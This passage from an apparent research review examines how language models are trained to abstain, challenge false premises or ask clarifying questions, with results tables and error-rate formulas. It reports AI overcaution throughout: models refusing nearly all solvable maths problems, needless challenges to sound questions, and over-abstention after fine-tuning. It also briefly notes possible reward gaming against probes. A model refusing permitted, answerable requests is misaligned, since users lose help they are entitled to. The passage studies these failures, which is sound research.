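| Training | Sound questions: correct | Sound questions: "I don't know" | Unanswerable questions: "I don't know" | Unanswerable questions: "I don't know" with the right reason |
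|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Larger set of examples | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Liang and colleagues favour the combination in the last row, which gave the highest number of correct answers to sound questions, but the model trained on the larger set of examples was slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its response was "I don't know" 54 percentage points more often for unanswerable questions than for sound ones, compared with 48 points for the combination. Its main weakness was that only 62% of the answers it gave to sound questions were right, compared with 72% for the combination.

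The model trained only with reinforcement learning also separated the two kinds of question well, with a difference of 53 points, but it seldom gave the right reason. It may have recognised that something was missing without learning to explain it. Or it may have learned to detect some feature of the way another model had rewritten the unanswerable problems. The abstention rates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

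### Penalties that stop a model from answering

A stronger penalty for wrong answers might seem a simple way to make a model more careful. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost λ points for a wrong answer. It began with an accuracy of p = 0.701 when it answered, so answering every problem would earn more than abstaining only if λ was below

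p/(1 − p) = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34

With penalties below this threshold, the model kept answering. At four times the threshold, an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 90%. At that penalty, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had originally solved in all eight attempts. A model that could judge its own chances would still have answered the easy problems.

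The model had learned to abstain from every problem. This can happen because training makes a whole style of reply more or less likely. If wrong answers are penalised heavily enough, the penalties early in training make right answers less likely too. Once the model has stopped answering, it no longer receives the rewards that would teach it which problems to attempt.

Wei and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B search results along with each question and varied the reward for abstaining. When they raised the reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, the abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%.

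### Training on beliefs and hidden states

If a model already has an internal signal of a flaw, training could use that signal directly. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this for false claims in the model's own writing. Probes on the model's hidden states supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to correct or retract those claims. A similar reward for objecting to a user's flawed request would need a probe that works on new kinds of flaw, but the probes Kamiński and colleagues tested often failed on them. Training could also change the hidden states so that the probe gives a better score while the model's replies remain just as inaccurate.

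*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains models that can gather evidence over several steps before answering, and has them write down their beliefs. In its tasks, a program can calculate exactly how likely each possible answer is, given the evidence so far. The reward penalises a guess made on too little evidence, even if the guess is right, and favours gathering more. In tests with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, most of the improvement seems to have come from this reward, since asking the model to write down its belief changed accuracy by only 3.8% on average. The method directly addresses the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it, but few real questions have exact probabilities that a program can calculate.

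*LatentRefusal* (2026) trains only a probe instead of retraining the language model. The probe reads the model's hidden states and blocks questions that a database cannot answer. The model's ordinary answers stay the same, but the probe produces only a probability, so something else has to explain to the user what is wrong.

### Existing recognition or a new habit

Fine-tuning may teach a model to use recognition it already has, or it may teach a new habit that depends on how a question looks. Laubrock provides the clearest example of the first, in a related task where the base versions of two open-weight models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, judged whether negated statements were true. Both answered "False" almost every time. OLMo 2's answers favoured the true statements only weakly, and Apertus's tended to rank false statements above true ones, yet probes on the hidden states separated true from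 false perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered accurately and the probes still separated the statements perfectly, so training had changed how the models used information they already had.

DeIllusionLLM probably also relies on an existing ability to recognise flaws, because it learned from Qwen's own diagnoses, which added no outside facts about the flaws. But its score of 67.8% could also reflect a new habit of objecting, since a model that objected to every science question in the FaultyScience style would score even higher.

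A test by Wei and colleagues shows how far such a habit can spread. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions in several ways and then gave it the mathematics problems in GSM8K. In the version based on R-Tuning, they trained the model to reply only "I don't know" to a question if none of 256 sampled answers had been right. The table gives percentages.

| Training on factual questions | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: wrong | GSM8K: abstained |
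|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Examples of correct answers | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Examples of correct answers and "I don't know" | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Three-way reward | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The model trained to say "I don't know" about some facts abstained on nearly all the mathematics problems, most of which it could solve before that training. Some of this caution may have been justified, because the training may also have made the model worse at solving them. Training on correct answers alone cut accuracy to 16.3%, probably because the model learned to give short answers without working through the problem. Reinforcement learning with the three-way reward avoided both the widespread abstention and the drop in accuracy.

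*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) also found that fine-tuning on examples of honest replies often generalised poorly. Yang, Chern and colleagues had more success when the target replies included a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident". Their model then declined 87.3% of questions about scientific papers published after its training, but only 5.1% of questions on familiar topics. The two sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the model could get much the same result just by declining questions about research papers.

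Liang and colleagues also tested their final model on sound and unanswerable questions from Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in its training, which gives a better idea of how well the skill transfers. Before training, the model abstained 15 points more often on the unanswerable questions than on the sound ones. Training raised that difference to 23 points, an increase of 8, compared with an increase of 57 on the main test set, which resembled the training data. Some of the improvement carried over to the new benchmark, but most of it did not.

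A more decisive experiment would train a model on one kind of flaw, such as missing numbers, and test it on another, such as false premises. Each flawed question would need a sound version with nearly the same wording, like the pairs that Du and Hu built. Probes before and after training, as in Laubrock's study, could show whether the model had become better at recognising flaws or only more likely to mention them.

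## When models object too often

Tests made up only of flawed requests, such as FaultyScience and BullshitBench, can't show how often a model objects needlessly, so evaluators have to score responses to sound requests too. The usefulness of a model's objections depends on how common flawed requests are.

Suppose 2% of requests are flawed, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both flawed and sound ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it catches 18 of the 20 flawed ones but also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 116 objections, about 16%, are justified. If 25% of requests are flawed, the same detector catches 225 of 250 and wrongly flags 75 of 750, so 75% of its objections are justified. In general,

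justified share = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

where q is the share of requests that are flawed, d is the share of flawed requests the detector flags, and f is the share of sound requests it flags.

The 25% figure is roughly the rate of flawed questions in CREPE's test set (751 of 3,004), which comes from forum posts. These posts ask about things people don't understand, so the rate in everyday chatbot use could be much lower. If only 2% of requests were flawed, a detector that catches 90% of them could flag at most about 1.8% of sound requests for at least half of its objections to be justified.

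Some models do keep false alarms that low. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models criticise false premises in requests for recommendations, gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests, one flawed and one sound but otherwise identical. The models detected 49.5% of the flaws, but they wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%). If 2% of requests were flawed, about 65% of their objections would be justified, four times the share for the detector that is right 90% of the time. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), models that process both images and text wrongly corrected only about 1% of sound conversation turns.

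### Telling a model to check premises

False alarms can become far more common when the prompt tells a model to look for problems. Wagner piloted this with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. The standard prompt asked for a short answer, while the other told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

With the second prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. It told one user that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged sound questions slightly more often than flawed ones. The prompt made both models much more willing to object but didn't help them tell which premises were false.

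Wagner then used a probe on the hidden states to decide which questions got the instruction. The probe was not trained on any of these questions. The 35% it rated most suspect got the instruction, and the rest got the standard prompt. The table compares this with giving the instruction to a random 35%. All figures in the table are percentages of questions the model challenged.

| Questions that got the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premise | Llama-3.1-8B: sound | Qwen2.5-7B: false premise | Qwen2.5-7B: sound |
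|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| Random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The probe clearly helped. With Llama, it removed about three quarters of the needless challenges and kept more than half of the justified ones. Wagner writes that this roughly tripled the challenges' precision, but if precision means the share of challenges that are justified, the table implies a smaller gain. That share rose from 56% to 75% in this sample, where half of the questions were flawed. It would rise from 30% to 50% at CREPE's natural rate of 25% flawed questions, and from under 3% to about 6% at a rate of 2%.

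The zeros in the first row make the models look more passive than they are. The standard prompt asked for an answer "in a few words" and allowed only 24 tokens, which left little room for an objection, while the other prompt allowed 48. The scoring also counted only explicit denials of a premise. Some of the challenges to "sound" questions may have been fair, since annotators can miss a false premise. Wagner did not test selecting questions by the model's own yes-or-no judgement of the premise. For Llama, that judgement had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.73 for the probe, so it might have provided part of the benefit without access to hidden states.

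Many of the justified challenges also contained poor corrections. Wagner used a language program to compare each reply with the correction that CREPE's annotators had written, and only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched. The program missed some good corrections because they were worded differently, but in other cases the model had replaced the user's false belief with another false belief. If the same share applied to the questions chosen by the probe, about 22% of all the false premises would get a matching correction.

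### A rule with two error limits

Wagner also proposes a rule for deciding when a model should answer at all. The rule uses two scores, one for whether the question is answerable and one for the model's confidence in its answer, and lets the model answer only if each score passes its own threshold. The thresholds have to meet two limits:

- The model answers at most 15% of unanswerable questions.
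- It answers at most 50% of the answerable questions that it would get wrong.

The second limit does not cap the share of answers that are wrong. For example, a model might get 40 questions right and 60 wrong if it answered all 100. A rule that let through all 40 right answers and 30 of the wrong ones would meet the limit, although 30 of the 70 answers given (43%) would be wrong.

To certify the rule, Wagner set the thresholds on one group of SelfAware questions, froze them, and counted errors on a second group. A rule can make few errors on a small sample by luck, so the test uses an upper bound, the highest true error rate that would still give so few errors 5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second group. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)⁴¹, which is 5% when p is about 0.07. It answered 3 of the 18 questions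 it would have got wrong, which gives a bound of 0.38. Both bounds are within the limits, so the rule passed. The two guarantees hold together with at least 90% confidence if new questions resemble those in the test.

In a third group of questions, Llama answered only 16 correctly. The two-threshold rule kept 12 of those answers (75%), a single confidence threshold that met the same limits kept 5 (31%), and a learned combination of the two scores kept 13. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold rule passed in 68 of them and kept 59% of correct answers on average. Using two scores still looks better than using one, but the 75% result was fairly lucky.

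Neither limit restricts needless abstention, so a model that never answered anything would meet both. On CREPE's false premises, the certified models came close to never answering. Wagner set a single limit there, allowing models to answer at most 15% of questions with a false premise. Four of the five models passed, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the final test. Llama did best, answering 25% of the sound questions and 7 of the 91 flawed ones. At CREPE's natural rate of false premises, about 29% of the questions Llama declined would have one, compared with 25% if it declined at random.

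The result on CREPE is worse mostly because the probes separate its questions much less well than SelfAware's. When the separation is this weak, strictly limiting one type of error causes many errors of the other type.

### Needless abstention after steering and fine-tuning

Steering often increases abstention on answerable questions almost as much as on unanswerable ones, as Lavi and colleagues found when they steered at full strength. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, steering on questions about religion changed the answer to "unknown" slightly more often when the context gave the answer (83.2% of questions) than when the question was ambiguous (79.6%).

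*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable queries on which the model abstains, alongside the usual abstention rate on queries that call for it. Its test queries come in pairs. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" makes it clear. Adding an abstention direction at some of the middle layers of Qwen3-4B raised both rates. Directions found from matched pairs had a stronger effect on both, so cleaner examples gave more control over abstention without making it more selective.

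A needless objection can also misinform the user. Lim and colleagues gave a model a passage stating that a network called vBNS installed one of the first high-speed links of its kind in February 1999, then asked what the network installed that year. The steered model replied that the passage contained no such information. On the question about Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, a steered Gemma model claimed that neither man had children, though both did.

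Fine-tuning a model to abstain can also make it decline questions that are answerable. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, 700 that an older copy of the game's wiki could answer and 300 about things added later. The models could use passages retrieved from the old wiki and their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version of it fine-tuned to abstain, did so on 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

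On this test set, that is about 268 justified abstentions and 395 needless ones. Retrieval failures can't explain most of the needless ones, because the search found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Two other models fine-tuned for abstention, including Abstain-R1, also abstained correctly more often but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. All three ended up on or near the best trade-off other models had already reached. So fine-tuning changed the models' caution much more than their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

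*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) likewise concludes that weak checking of presuppositions degrades general question answering. Its grading scale separates two ways a model can mishandle a sound question. The worse is to say that the question rests on a false claim, or to refuse for that reason. The milder is to give a partial or indirect answer out of doubt about the question, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

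Training against sycophancy can also go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models resist a user's unsupported objections but change their answer when the user offers real evidence. The methods it tested often improved one of these behaviours but worsened the other. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models, which may be why they were hard to separate. If the user is always wrong in a pushback test, a model that never changes its answer would score well.

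### How users react to refusals and questions

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to rate 18 replies each, a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers. They rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Training models on ratings like these would favour inventing an answer over declining.

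Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. With 2 refusals in 18 replies, adding a reason such as a lack of relevant information raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 4 refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be chance. People also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

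All of these questions had answers, so every refusal was needless from the user's point of view. People might be happier with a reply that explains what is wrong with a flawed question, and the study doesn't test that. Nor did any refusal offer a next step. (Benchmarks such as OR-Bench measure needless refusals on safety topics, which are a separate problem.)

Asking the user a question is more popular than refusing, but it has a less visible drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a lock would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one.

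People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who had not. They also spent less time reading the answer, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer when the mistake was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The questions seem to have increased trust in the answer without helping people separate good answers from bad ones. Part of the effect may come from the answers themselves, which followed the preferences people had just given.

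### Decline, correct, ask or assume

The best response depends on what the user loses if the model guesses wrong. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Under this rule, the assistant should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the time it takes to ask a question. It should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, but take more care when a mistake is hard to reverse, such as a payment or message sent to the wrong person.

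A rough formula captures the trade-off. If the model's guess about what the user means is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs C and a question costs k, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)C > k

With p = 0.9, asking is better only if a wrong guess is more than ten times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. A user who asks how many people live in Georgia loses little if the model guesses the country, and nothing if it gives both figures with labels. The owner who left out the dog's weight could give a harmful dose if the model guesses wrong, so the model should ask or give a conditional answer. Stating an assumption lowers C only if the user reads it before acting on the answer, because they can then catch a wrong guess.

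For long tasks, C includes the work wasted on the wrong interpretation. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies research agents, which write long reports, and sorts their replies to vague requests by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the ambiguity. The scale in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* also separates stating an assumption from failing to notice the ambiguity.

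Declining without more detail makes sense mainly when no corrected question is obvious and the model can't say what would help. Even then, the model's reason for declining has to be right. *Abstain-R1* distinguishes a reply that asks for the missing fact from one that asks for something the problem doesn't need. Both count as abstentions, but the second sends the user to look for the wrong thing.

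Saying that a premise is false also takes more evidence than saying that the answer is unknown. One question from Thakur and colleagues asks how much protection copper horse armor gives in Minecraft. The answer is 4 points, but the item was too new to appear in the retrieved pages. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages listed only other kinds of horse armor and that it would need to know whether a copper kind exists. Qwen3 32B also noticed a gap but treated the unfamiliar item as nonexistent, saying that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points.

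Written reasoning made unsupported denials more common in some models. Without retrieved pages, turning on reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. The lost abstentions most often became unsupported denials. A model could score well on benchmarks that reward objections by denying anything unfamiliar.

### Repairing an obvious slip

Sometimes a flaw has no bearing on what the user wants to know. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a question about the CEO of InnoTech, which the user wrongly calls a Google subsidiary. The supplied passage names the CEO as John Doe, and the benchmark accepts "John Doe" as a complete answer. Refusing would be unhelpful, and a long correction about who owns InnoTech would be tedious. People often make small slips, and a listener who can tell what they mean usually just answers. Answering the question the user meant is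 easiest to justify when only one correction is plausible and the user would agree with it at once, as with a misspelt name.

When a model repairs a question silently, the user can't tell whether it repaired the question correctly, or at all. When DeIllusionLLM ignored the minus signs on the weights of the gears, its answer probably fit what the user meant, but the question still had more than one answer. A note such as "assuming the weights are positive" would have given the user a chance to check the question. Silent repair also leaves false beliefs uncorrected, so the user who asks about InnoTech may go on to write that Google owns it.

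A vague correction may do little better than no correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers read replies to a student who had asked for study resources about a false statement. They rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation, not hedged wording, reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even after an explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%.

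Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that mixed agreement with indirect correction had a significant effect. With three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only about 25 people, so the difference could be due to chance or to a real difference in how people read corrections. The length of the replies may matter more than their tone. Replies to requests like the student's averaged about 47 lines, and the correction took up only two or three. A short correction in the first sentence would be easier to notice, although the study didn't test that.

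In the same paper, starting the reply with "Wait a minute" made models challenge false statements more often, but in some cases they also challenged true ones more often.

A request that appears mistaken may be correct. Qwen3 32B denied that copper horse armor existed, then added that if the user had meant golden horse armor, the answer was 7 points. The user had meant copper. Because the reply stated the substitution, a player who knew about the new item could reject it, whereas a bare "7" would have given no warning. Thakur and colleagues point out that another AI system reading the reply might not detect the problem even when the model states it, because that system may also lack information about the item.
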